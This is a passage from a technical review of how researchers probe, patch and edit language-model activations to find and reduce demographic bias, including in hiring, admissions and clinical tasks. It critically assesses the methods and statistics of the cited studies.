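Other studies have found both higher and lower scores. According to *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reached an AUC of up to 0.995 for gender, race and socioeconomic status from indirect cues, mostly in middle layers. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) probed the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for which of four ethnic groups a statement was about, with around 75% accuracy in all three. These scores depend so heavily on the cues and the test data that they can't be used to rank the models by how much information about people's groups they encode.

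### Memorised names and correlated properties

A linear probe with thousands of weights can separate twenty names in almost any way, including at random. If the same names appear in training and testing, it may score well by memorising which name belongs to which group. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this kind of memorisation. Their control task gives each word a random label and trains the same type of probe to predict it. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

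selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a complex probe identifies the gender of names with 95% accuracy, but also learns labels randomly assigned to those names with 90% accuracy. Its selectivity is only 5 points, so it could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising the names. If a simpler probe scores 88% on gender and 55% on random labels, its selectivity is 33 points, and its lower gender score is better evidence that the activations organise names by gender. Testing on names that were not in training also helps rule out memorisation, since no probe can predict a new name's random label better than chance.

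A probe with high selectivity may still be relying on something correlated with gender, such as a name's rarity or the writer's style. The random labels in the control task have no connection with either, so the probe would still do badly on that task. Hu and colleagues found an example in clinical notes that mentioned only a patient's language or country. They compared the probe's direction for each race with the model's output vocabulary. For White patients, the direction matched words such as "Russia" and "Moscow", because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in the data. That probe might fail on a White patient from Ohio. When the notes stated race explicitly, the probes' directions mostly matched general racial terms.

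Researchers studying prompt pairs can guard against this by training a probe on stated groups and testing it on names. They can also compare names that are similar in rarity and social class. If the probe still separates the groups, neither memorisation nor differences in rarity or class can easily explain its success.

### Readable information that the model does not use

Even an accurate probe may detect information that the later layers don't use. Information about a name, for example, can remain in the residual stream simply because no component removes it.

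In Robbani's survey simulation, a probe on a single attention head came 21% to 31% closer to a group's real answers than the model's own predictions did. The model's activations evidently contained useful information that its answers didn't reflect. Robbani also replaced activations to see where identity affected the predictions. The effect was clearest for a pair of attributes whose arrangement inside the model matched real opinion poorly, while the pair with the best match showed no reliable effect in any single layer.

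Chen and colleagues found a smaller mismatch of this kind. They trained a second set of probes on the last token of the user's message, without the added sentence about the user, and these were slightly less accurate, at 91% to 96%. They then pushed the model's activations along the directions from both sets and asked 30 questions for each attribute. GPT-4 judged whether the answers matched the intended groups. Pushes along the less accurate probes' directions succeeded on 93% to 100% of questions, compared with 80% to 93% for the more accurate probes. In one case, after a push towards low social class, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, though it had suggested some before. Pushing along these directions can therefore change the model's answers, but the experiment used a strong push over ten layers and doesn't show how much ordinary conversations change them.

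Hu and colleagues found the same problem with individual neurons, the units inside an MLP block. In Llama, which often misclassified White patients as Asian, neurons linked to Asian countries and languages were more active than those linked to explicit racial terms. But changing the neurons linked to racial terms corrected more of the errors.

### Removing what a probe reads

Earlier researchers hoped to remove bias by deleting the information that probes detect. In 2020, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection in *Null It Out*. The method trains a linear classifier to predict gender, for example, and then removes the part of each activation that lies along the classifier's direction:

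new x = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

Once the direction a linear classifier uses to predict gender is removed from the activations, that classifier gives every input the same score. Another classifier may still find gender along a different direction, so the method keeps training classifiers and removing the directions they use until linear classifiers do no better than chance. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does this in one calculation. It makes the average activation the same for every group while changing the activations as little as possible. A logistic probe trained on the result can do no better than one that ignores the activations.

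This guarantee covers only linear probes. Suppose that, after erasure, one number in the activation is always 0 for group A and is −1 or +1 equally often for group B. Both groups average 0, so a logistic probe trained on this number gives it a weight of zero. But the number's absolute value still separates the groups perfectly, and a later MLP block could compute it.

Gonen and Goldberg had already found in 2019 that bias can remain after it appears to have been removed. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, they examined word embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers, after other researchers had removed a gender direction from them. Words stereotyped as male still clustered together, as did words stereotyped as female, and a classifier could still tell the two groups apart. For example, "nurse" and "receptionist" stayed close together even when neither was closer to "she" than to "he".

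### Whether internal bias predicts biased output

Some researchers measure how strongly a model internally associates groups with other concepts, then check whether the scores match bias in its output. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, derive vectors for concepts such as "doctor", "male" and "female", using linear classifiers as a first step. Their bias score is the difference between the similarity of "doctor" to "male" and to "female". They report rank correlations above 0.85 between their scores and established bias measures.

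The full results are much less consistent. Across four measures of output bias, the correlations ranged from 0.77 to 0.94 in Gemma 2 9B, but from 0.14 to 0.94 in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation was 1.00 for one measure and −0.94 for another. These values are consistent with rankings of only six items, so a few changes of rank could alter them greatly. An internal score that predicts one kind of output bias in one model evidently must be checked again for any other model or measure.

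Internal and output measures often disagree, and Hai and Li suggest this is partly because internal tests usually contain a group marker in every sentence, while most text that a deployed model receives has none. A model could therefore have a strong internal association that its input rarely triggers.

There is some evidence that a model's output follows the group it infers. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares the race a prompt was meant to signal with the race the model inferred from it. The inferred race predicted the model's responses in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and in those seven it had a larger effect than the intended race. But the reading difficulty of the text predicted responses in all nine. The prompts differed in wording as well as in the race they signaled, so the regression can't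 establish that the inference about race caused the responses.

Groups of users can also receive different advice because they discuss different things. In the real conversations they studied, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found that salary recommendations tended to be lower when users had earlier discussed job searches, which younger users did more often. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged about $360, while two individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. Topic was the best predictor of these individual differences, but including it reduced the estimated influence of demographics by only about 14%, so it seems to explain a small part of the group differences. Prompt pairs remove this source of disparity because both prompts have the same topic.

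### The same probe in two contexts

To test whether registration explains why the outcome gap differs between contexts, a researcher needs to apply the same probe to prompts where the gap is large and prompts where it is close to zero. Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts would suit this test, because adding company details produced gaps that were almost absent without them. None of the probing studies described here made that comparison, although two came close.

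Van Koevering and Field found that the gender of a sign-off name could be read from the model's activations but had virtually no effect on the complexity of the response, whereas writing style could be read and did have an effect. They conclude that the model encodes the name's gender without using it. However, their experiment compares two cues rather than one cue in two contexts. The probes also used Llama, while the response results for names may come from GPT-4, which a footnote gives as the default model, because the section on names doesn't specify another.

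In 2025, Neplenbroek and colleagues kept the conversation the same and varied the question that followed. When the user asked directly about their own race or another attribute, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Indirect requests sometimes produced stereotyped answers. After a conversation about stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop when asked for a story about the user's culture. Each token's activation depends only on the text up to that point, so the activations for the conversation were identical whichever question followed, and the difference must have arisen after the question began. However, these answers are not decisions about people, and the models may have been trained specifically not to state a user's race.

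The order of the prompt matters for the same reason. If the name comes before the company description, the name's activations are the same in both contexts. Researchers should therefore apply the probe to the last token, where the model produces its decision. They should also train it on a mixture of contexts and test it on new names. If a probe trained in one context fails in another, the group may still be readable there along a different direction, so researchers should train a new probe in that context before concluding that the information is absent.

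Accuracy alone could hide a difference between the contexts, so Hai and Li also measure separation, the distance between the groups' average activations relative to the spread within each group. If the activations follow bell curves, a separation of 6 gives an accuracy of 99.9%, and a separation of 12 gives almost exactly 100%. Both contexts would look equally readable, even though the separation was twice as large in one. Explicit markers produced separations of about 8 to 40 in their models, a range where accuracy barely changes.

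If the separation is much greater in the context with the large gap, registration remains a possible explanation, and changing the activations could test it. If the separation is the same in both contexts, registration cannot explain why the gap differs. The difference might then come from how the model uses or suppresses the group information, but a probe for the group cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

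## Patching: which components carry the bias?

Patching can show whether a model's answer depends on the group information that a probe detects.

### Patching one prompt pair

Suppose a model reads two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and answers yes or no to each. A researcher can measure in four steps how much of the name's influence on the answer passes through one attention head.

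1. Run the model on the original prompt and record the margin between the logits for yes and no.
2. Run it on the altered prompt, which has the other name, and save the head's output.
3. Run the original prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the new margin.

The change in the margin is the head's indirect effect:

indirect effect = margin(original prompt, head's output from altered prompt) − margin(original prompt)

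Suppose the margin is 0.8 for the original prompt and 0.2 for the altered one, so changing the name has a total effect of −0.6. If patching the head lowers the margin from 0.8 to 0.5, its indirect effect is −0.3, half of the total. If the researcher instead runs the altered prompt while holding the head at its original output, and the margin is 0.45, the direct effect, through all other routes, is −0.35. The two effects add up to −0.65 rather than −0.6 because later components don't respond in proportion to their input. For the same reason, the shares of several heads need not add up to 100%.

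The altered prompt determines what the patch tests. Replacing the name with one from another group tests the difference between the two groups, while replacing it with a meaningless placeholder such as "abc" tests everything the name contributes, including the fact that it is a name. In either case, the two prompts usually have to line up token for token so that each saved activation has a position to go into.

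Some researchers instead damage the input and see which activation repairs the output. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, add random noise to the word for the group, restore one activation to its undamaged value, and compute

normalised effect = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the model's preference for a stereotyped sentence over an anti-stereotyped one, such as saying that Italy is full of "lazy" people rather than "diligent" ones. A value of 1 means that the one activation restores the whole preference. This ratio is convenient within one template but unreliable for comparing contexts. In a context with no gap, the denominator is close to zero and even a trivial effect can look large, so contexts should be compared using the unnormalised effects.

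### Gender in GPT-2

The method came to bias research from medical statistics. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. Causal mediation analysis separates the direct effect from the indirect one. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied it to GPT-2, treating the model's heads and neurons as the intermediate steps through which a prompt affects the output.

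In an example from Vig and colleagues, the model continued "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, which here is about 93. Over 2,873 prompts of this kind, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 Small and 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so training produces nearly all of the effect.

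The attention experiment used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared two continuations, "was caring" and "was screaming". The researchers then changed "she" to "he" and patched the resulting attention weights into the original run. Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and the first six heads selected by the search were in layers 4 and 5. Among neurons, the word embeddings and the first layer had the largest effects. Gender information seems to enter with the profession word, and heads in the middle layers then connect the pronoun to a person.

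Some of what Vig and colleagues located is ordinary grammar. A model should expect "he" after "the man", and the same components may both apply that rule and produce the stereotype about nurses. Stereotypes do play some part, since effects were larger for professions that people rated as more gendered (correlations of 0.35 to 0.45).

### Estimating the effect of every edge

Later studies look for edges, the connections between components, rather than whole components. As the formula from Zhang and colleagues implies, a component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so a researcher can replace one earlier component's contribution to one later component without changing the others. But even GPT-2 Small has more than 32,000 edges, and testing each one in a separate run would take too long.

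Edge attribution patching estimates all of them from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the score is to a small change at each point:

estimated effect = gradient · (altered activation − original activation)

Suppose an early component writes (1.0, 0.4) on the original prompt and (0.6, 0.6) on the altered one, a difference of (−0.4, 0.2). If the gradient of the margin along one edge is (1.5, 0.5), patching that edge changes the margin by an estimated 1.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.2 = −0.5.

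The estimate extrapolates from the model's response to a tiny change, so it can be wrong for a large one. Suppose the later component passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If its input is 0.1 on the original prompt and −1 on the altered one, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is −1.1, but the true change is only −0.1. If the input instead goes from −0.1 to 1, the gradient and the estimate are both zero, but the true change is 1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes attribution patching as a fast way to find candidates, which researchers then check with exact patching.

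### Edges for nationality and gender bias

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) applied edge attribution patching to GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 2. To measure nationality bias, they gave the models prompts such as "Afghan people are so" for 224 nationalities and used a classifier to judge whether each of the ten most likely next words made the sentence positive or negative. To measure gender bias, they put 320 professions into sentences such as one about a doctor who made a mistake, and counted the male and female words the models predicted. Most of their altered prompts used "Emirati", for which they had found no nationality bias, or "broadcaster", which produced the most gender-neutral predictions.

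They conclude that only a few layers encode the bias. This fits GPT-2 Small, where the important edges were mainly in layers 2 to 6, better than Llama 2, where they were in layers 0 to 11 and 30 to 31, 14 of its 32 layers. Lowering the bias score by 90% could take as many as 40% of the top edges in these two models and 60% in GPT-2 Large. The score in these experiments counts only the probability of positive or male words, so damage that makes those words less likely would also lower it.

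The set of important edges changed easily. Putting "As expected," in front of the nationality prompt barely alters its meaning, yet the two versions shared almost no important edges. The important edges for gender were more consistent, overlapping substantially between a sentence about a mistake and one about a miracle. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare also changed the important edges for nationality, but left the bias unchanged. The model may have switched to other routes. But if many edges have similar scores, a small disturbance could also reorder the ranking without changing the computation much. Circuits can vary even when researchers only resample the prompts.

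Chandna and colleagues then replaced the activations on the top-ranked edges with those from the altered prompts. In GPT-2 Small, this reduced bias on the first nationality prompt by 36%. It also lowered performance by 23% on CoLA, a test of recognising grammatical sentences, and by 20% on finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. They interpret this as a trade-off between reducing bias and preserving other abilities, but their results vary a lot. In Llama 2, bias on the "As expected" version fell by 35% with almost no loss on either test, while in GPT-2 Large, bias on the plain version rose by 9%.

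### "We" and "they"

Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (October 2026) used the same method in *Localized, unstable, and entangled* to study a bias towards whichever group the prompt calls "we". They put 165 identities, from liberals to nurses, into four templates to make 660 prompts, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so". Their main score is the probability of positive next words minus that of negative ones, with both lists taken from human ratings of how happy words are. They tested GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B.

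Prama and colleagues altered the prompts by replacing either the identity with "abc" or "we" with "they". Only the change from "we" to "they" compares an ingroup with an outgroup, since replacing the identity measures how much it affects the tone of the next word. They still used the "abc" prompts in most later experiments because these usually produced circuits that came closer to the full model's score.

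To test a circuit, they kept its 30 top-ranked edges, ablated all the others, and measured how far the score moved from that of the full model. The differences look small until one sees how small the full scores were:

| Model | "We" prompts: full score | Difference with 30 edges | Difference as share of full score | "They" prompts: full score | Difference with 30 edges | Difference as share of full score |
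|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 | 61% | 0.293 | 0.203 | 69% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 | 86% | 0.289 | 0.220 | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 | 81% | 0.246 | 0.209 | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 | 64% | 0.267 | 0.190 | 71% |

Prama and colleagues write that the circuits recover a substantial portion of the signal. If the differences are shortfalls, 30 edges recovered between 14% and 39% of it. That is still notable when each Llama model has more than 500,000 edges, but most of the score depends on edges outside the circuit. The researchers preferred their main score to one that counts only positive words because the main score's raw differences were generally smaller. As a share of the full score, however, the positive-only version did better in six of the eight comparisons with "abc".

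A more basic problem is that all four models' full scores were higher on "they" prompts than on "we" prompts, and a higher score means more positive words. If the sign has the same meaning in both columns, the next-word scores show the opposite of the bias that the circuits are supposed to explain. The expected bias did appear when the models wrote 30 tokens for each of 75 prompt pairs, with "we" texts scoring 0.057 to 0.108 higher. So the bias in the longer texts may not have the same source as the next-word scores used to rank the edges.

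### What happened when they patched random edges

Prama and colleagues also patched the top-ranked edges and compared the result with patching an equal number of randomly chosen active edges. Besides CoLA, they tested the models on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and on WikiText-2, which measures perplexity. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, and a working model usually scores well below 100. These are the results for 1% of the edges:

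| Model | Edges patched | Fall in bias score | Fall in CoLA | Fall in HellaSwag | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | top-ranked | 3.2% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 440 |
| | random | 1.6% | 13.0% | 5.5% | 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | top-ranked | 14.8% | 12.3% | 23.7% | 2,020 |
| | random | 5.7% | 15.8% | 29.0% | 1,536,265 |
| Llama 2 7B | top-ranked | 26.4% | 18.2% | 64.2% | 6,256 |
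| | random | 6.3% | 16.4% | 65.6% | 8,023 |
| Llama 3 8B | top-ranked | 35.6% | 20.7% | 54.0% | 101,349 |
| | random | 9.9% | 19.0% | 50.4% | 303,301 |

Patching the top-ranked edges lowered the bias score two to four times as much as patching random ones, so the ranking contains information about the score. But patching random edges reduced performance on CoLA and HellaSwag about as much, and on WikiText-2 more. This makes it harder to interpret the losses on these tasks as evidence that the bias edges overlap with general language processing, as Prama and colleagues conclude. Patching thousands of edges at once seems to break these models whichever edges one chooses. The researchers acknowledge that this may account for some of the fall in bias.

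When the researchers patched the top 5% of edges in GPT-2 Small, the bias score fell by 5.7%. Removing the top 5% cut the total attribution score by at least 90%. That second figure makes the bias look much more concentrated than it is, because the researchers ranked the edges by their attribution scores, so removing the highest-ranked ones is bound to lower the total.

In Llama 2, the important edges were mostly in layers 16 to 23, none of which Chandna and colleagues had identified in their earlier study of a model from the same family. The two studies used different prompts and scores, so the edges may be specific to a particular sentence-completion task rather than involved in bias in general. After fine-tuning on Shakespeare, GPT-2 Small kept 92% of its top 300 edges for "we" prompts, while Llama 2 kept 2%.

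Yahia and colleagues found much more stability when they compared pretrained and post-trained versions of three small models, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. The layers and token positions that carried stereotypes hardly changed, and patching activations from one version into the other had nearly the same effect. Yahia and colleagues restored everything at a given layer and token, so their results are compatible with the unstable edges. Information about a group can keep passing through the same layers while the ranking of thousands of individual edges changes.

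### Patching a group into a medical record

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) patched OLMo-7B-Instruct while it wrote and assessed clinical cases, which is closer to making decisions about people than scoring next words is. When asked for an example patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the model described a woman 98% of the time. In US data, about 64% of patients with the disease are women.

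Researchers ran the sentence "The patient is Male", saved the MLP output at the word "Male", and inserted it at the end of the disease name in a prompt for a patient case. The insertion worked best at layer 18. At its original size, the saved output did not change the patient's gender for sarcoidosis or multiple sclerosis, but at twice that size or more it made every patient male and left the rest of the case largely the same. The activation for "prostate", taken from a prompt about prostate cancer, also worked. Scaled up five times, it turned "she" into "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about nurses, secretaries and similar professions. Race was more spread out across layers, so patching one layer had a weaker effect and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better.

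Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of patients with anxiety, removed the gendered words, and patched in a gender or a race at the last token. The model predicted a risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often for women than for men, and 8.25 points more often for Black patients than for White ones. These effects varied considerably between the four prompts. Stating the gender or race in the text instead gave differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points. In a separate test with one case for each comparison, patching also slightly changed how high the model ranked the correct diagnosis.

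The prompts were otherwise identical, so the inserted activation must have caused these differences. For gender, it had about the same effect as stating the patient's gender in the record. For race, its effect was nearly twice that of stating race, which may be noise or a consequence of doubling the activation. But the researchers inserted information that the summaries did not contain, so they showed that the model can act on this information, but not where it normally picks it up from a patient's record. Patching between two records that state different genders, without scaling the activation, would test that more directly.

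### Heads that also do other work

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (August 2026), Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff studied five models that score how well a document matches a search query, using male, female and neutral versions of the documents. Patching showed that the gendered words already affected the score at the input embeddings. To follow the signal from there, they used path patching. They patched one component, saved a later component's resulting output, then inserted only that output into a fresh run. In most of the models, a few heads in the last layers carried much of the difference.

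Ablating these heads generally reduced the score differences, except in the pairs of gendered and neutral documents whose scores differed most. In those pairs, the neutral word also appeared in the query, for example "partner" in a search about when a partner is too tall. The same heads paid more attention to query words when a document was relevant, so the researchers infer that they match terms as well as carry gender information.

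This is one of the few location studies that offers a reason why a gap might depend on context. For some queries, a neutral document may score higher because it repeats a word from the query, a reason that has little to do with attitudes to men or women. However, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff sorted each pair by which version scored higher, so their analysis concerns sensitivity to gendered wording rather than a consistent preference for one gender.

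Adiga, Nushi and Chandrasekaran (2025), in *Attention Speaks Volumes*, located bias from attention alone. Their prompts mention two people and ask a question the text cannot answer, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. At each layer, they measured how strongly the last token attended to the person the model favoured. The layers with the most attention were typically in the last third of the model. They then reduced attention to that person in the top three layers, searching separately for each prompt for the reduction that brought the two answers closest to equal probability. Their score is the average of

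exp(1 − b)

where b is the probability of the likelier answer divided by that of the other. It is 1 when the answers are equally likely and 0.37 when one is twice as likely. On questions about age, the score for the model GPT-J rose from 0.309 to 0.746.

Reducing attention in the selected layers worked better than reducing it in random or low-ranked layers, so attention there does affect the choice. But the bias may arise elsewhere, and these layers may simply be where the model looks up the people in the question. Less attention to either person would probably make that person a less likely answer, whether the preference came from a stereotype or from the order of the names. Adiga and colleagues also tried ranking layers by the difference in attention between the two people, a more direct measure of favouring one of them, but the score reached only 0.609.

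### Comparing locations between contexts

Nearly all of this work compares groups within one template. It can identify a route by which gender or nationality reaches the output, but it can't explain why the gap is larger in c2 than in c1. Van Koevering and Field, however, patched between their two versions of each request, which differ in gendered writing style. Replacing activations in the first eight layers of Llama-3.2-3B changed the output most. But they measured any change in next-word probabilities, which may not change the quality of the response. In a correlational comparison of a model's internal activity, *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that biased responses involve more activity than unbiased ones in parts the paper associates with noticing information, and less in parts it associates with abstract reasoning.

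The models are also small or old. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and most of the others have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The scores usually cover a single word or a fixed sentence, and *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that such scores are often too narrow for behaviour that develops over a longer response. One example is a hiring decision that a model reaches after several paragraphs of reasoning.

A more informative experiment would patch the same pair of names in both contexts and compare each component's indirect effect. Suppose a head that reads the name lowers the margin by 0.4 in c2. If the model doesn't use the name in c1, the head should have no effect there. If the model suppresses the name's influence, the head still lowers the margin by 0.4 in c1, but a later MLP block raises it by, say, 0.35.

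Ordinary patching could confuse these two cases. The later layers recompute after the patch, so the MLP block would cancel the patched signal as well, and the head would appear to have an effect of only −0.05. If the researcher holds the MLP block at its original output while patching the head, the full −0.4 should appear. Edge scores could also reveal the suppression, because the route from the head straight to the output would have a negative score and the route through the MLP block a positive one. But both edge studies above took absolute values, so their rankings would not distinguish an edge that cancels bias from one that produces it.

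Researchers could also keep the name fixed and patch between the contexts, for instance by replacing a head's output at the last token of c2 with its output from c1. If the gap then shrinks, that head carries information about the context that the bias depends on. This is difficult when c2 contains a company description that c1 lacks, because the tokens no longer line up. Adding neutral text of the same length to c1 would solve that, provided the added text does not change the gap.

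## Editing race and gender directions in hiring and admissions tasks

Patching a component replaces its entire output, which may carry information about much more than the applicant's race or gender. Editing along a direction is narrower because it changes each activation only along one line that tracks race or gender. If the outcome gap then closes, either the gap depended on information along that line or the edit disrupted the decision in some other way.

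### Three edits along one line

Researchers usually find the direction from a difference in means. Let m_A and m_B be the model's average activations, at one layer, over prompts for group A and group B. Then

d = m_A − m_B and u = d / |d|

where |d| is the length of d, so u points the same way and has length 1. Each layer and token position gives a different d. As *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes, some researchers choose among these candidates by hand, often taking the one with the strongest effect, while others use a numerical criterion. The best of many candidates tends to look better than it is, so it needs a test on new prompts.

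The position of an activation x along the line is x · u. Three edits change it:

| Edit | New activation | New position |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | x + αd | shifted by α times the distance between the groups |
| Directional ablation | x − (x · u)u | zero |
| Affine editing | x − (x · u − b)u | b, the midpoint between the groups |

Here α sets the strength of the push, and b = (m_A · u + m_B · u) / 2.

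Suppose activations have only two numbers, and the group averages are (10, 5) and (7, 1). Then d = (3, 4), its length is 5, and u = (0.6, 0.8). Group A's average has position 10 along u and group B's has position 5, so b is 7.5. Suppose an applicant's activation is (14, 2), which also has position 10. Steering with α = −1 gives (11, −2), at position 5, the same as group B's average. Ablation gives (8, −6), at position 0. Affine editing gives (12.5, 0), at position 7.5. None of the edits changes the part of the activation perpendicular to u, and that part might hold the applicant's qualifications.

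In this example zero is not a neutral value, because it is 5 below group B's average and 10 below group A's. Ablation therefore gives every applicant a value that the model may rarely produce. Affine editing also gives every applicant the same value, but it moves each group's average by only 2.5.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes adding a direction as a test of whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, and removing it (ablation) as evidence about whether it is necessary. Necessity matters more for an outcome gap, since adding a large amount of the direction can change decisions that the ordinary difference between two names does not.

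### A race subspace found by training

A model can also represent a property along several directions, which together form a subspace. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, looked for a race subspace in two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The models decided whether to admit applicants to one of 20 universities or hire them for one of 40 roles. Each profile had a first name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or White people and three qualifications, such as grade average and the number of recommendation letters.

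In relative terms, Gemma's admission rate was 26% higher for White than for Black applicants, and Llama's hiring rate was 60% higher for Asian than for White applicants. In the sample on which Nguyen and Tan tested their edits, Gemma admitted 62% of White and 50% of Black applicants, and Llama hired 83% of Asian and 50% of White applicants.

To find the subspace, they used a method called distributed alignment search:

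1. Take two profiles with different names and qualifications, a source and a target.
2. Give the model the target's qualifications with the source's name, and record its answer. This is the answer that a successful edit should produce.
3. Run the model on the unchanged target profile, but replace the part of its activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of the source's activation.
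4. Adjust the subspace by training until the answers in steps 2 and 3 agree as often as possible.

If P is the projection onto the subspace, step 3 computes

new h = h(target) − P h(target) + P h(source)

The two profiles also differ in qualifications, so a subspace that transferred those would give wrong answers. Nguyen and Tan balanced the test pairs so that an edit that did nothing would be right about half the time. Gemma's best subspaces reached 85% accuracy for admissions and 84% for hiring. Both were at the last token of the prompt, in the middle layers. Llama's stayed below 75%.

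The averages of four groups can differ along at most three directions, but Nguyen and Tan used much larger subspaces, with 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions and 1,000 of Llama's 3,072. With so many dimensions, training may find a subspace that changes the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, which is a known cause of false positives in subspace patching.

### What the edits did to Gemma and Llama

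Nguyen and Tan then made two edits. Race averaging gives all applicants the same average values inside the subspace, much as affine editing does along a line. Race projection removes the subspace, which is ablation in many dimensions. To score the results, they calculated the standard deviation of the model's four decisions on each profile of qualifications, with one decision per race and 1 for yes or 0 for no. They then averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile that the model accepts under three races and rejects under the fourth contributes 43.3. A model that rejects everyone scores zero, so the score is hard to interpret without the acceptance rate.

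| Model and task | Original score | Race averaging | Race projection | Projection of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | 2.60 | 0, rejects everyone |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | 0, rejects everyone | 0, rejects everyone |
| Llama, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 | 9.48 | 1.10, accepts under 1% |
| Llama, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 | 0, rejects everyone | 0, accepts under 1% |

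Race averaging lowered Gemma's bias score by 57% in admissions and 38% in hiring, while raising its overall acceptance rate by no more than 5 percentage points. Instructions in the prompt were much less effective. A request not to discriminate raised Gemma's bias score in hiring from 8.55 to 20.34, and four of the six instructions made it reject every job applicant.

In Llama's hiring decisions, averaging reversed the bias and made it larger. The acceptance rate for Asian applicants fell from 83% to 20%, and the rate for White applicants rose from 50% to 85%. Averaging makes the subspace identical for everyone, so the new 65-point advantage must come from information about the name that lies outside it. That information may have favoured White applicants all along while the subspace favoured Asian applicants more strongly, in which case the search found only one of two opposing influences.

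The edits also transferred poorly. Nguyen and Tan trained a subspace on admissions prompts written as sentences and applied it to the same profiles written as bulleted lists. Averaging then cut Gemma's overall acceptance rate from 41% to below 4%, and no group's rate stayed above about 5%. Perhaps the same 500 dimensions also represent qualifications when the prompt is a list, so averaging made every applicant look mediocre. A subspace trained on lists worked moderately well on sentences, which Nguyen and Tan call puzzling. None of Llama's subspaces reduced bias usefully in a new setting.

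Transfer worked best from admissions to hiring, where averaging lowered Gemma's score from 7.28 to 2.67. But removing a random subspace lowered it to 3.95 and, in this test, did not make the model reject everyone. The two edits had even more similar effects on the outcome gap between White and Black applicants, which fell from 9.75 points to 0.75 with the race subspace and to 1.75 with the random one. Most of the apparent improvement may therefore have little to do with race.

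### How company details brought the gap back

Karvonen and Marks tested larger models on full résumés for IT jobs. They signalled race and gender with names and pronouns, and put one of four anti-bias instructions in every prompt. These ranged in length from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph argument that favouring any group is unfair.

With a plain job prompt, these instructions seemed to work. The researchers then added Meta's name, its office locations and text from its careers page. Averaged over the four instructions, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from about 2 points to more than 11. Its gap ranged from 4 to 15 points depending on how the instruction was worded. With the same text, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Each of these gaps favoured Black applicants. Gender gaps were generally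 smaller and favoured women.

Later studies also find that instructions to ignore race or gender fail. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés. All five favoured women. Telling them to disregard gender did not reduce the bias, but deleting the name removed nearly all of it. According to *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), instructions to ignore race and gender made models' answers less like the ones they gave when they did not have that information.

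Company text also made the models stricter, which could widen a gap even if they treated race the same way as before. Mistral accepted 87% of applicants with the plain prompt and 40% with Meta's text, so more applicants were near the borderline. If the margins follow a bell curve with a constant spread, a shift that produces a 2-point gap at 87% acceptance would produce a gap of about 3.5 points at 40%. The observed gap was 11.6 points, so most of the increase needs another explanation unless the company text also reduced the spread of the margins. Karvonen and Marks report acceptance rates rather than margins, so their results cannot rule that out.

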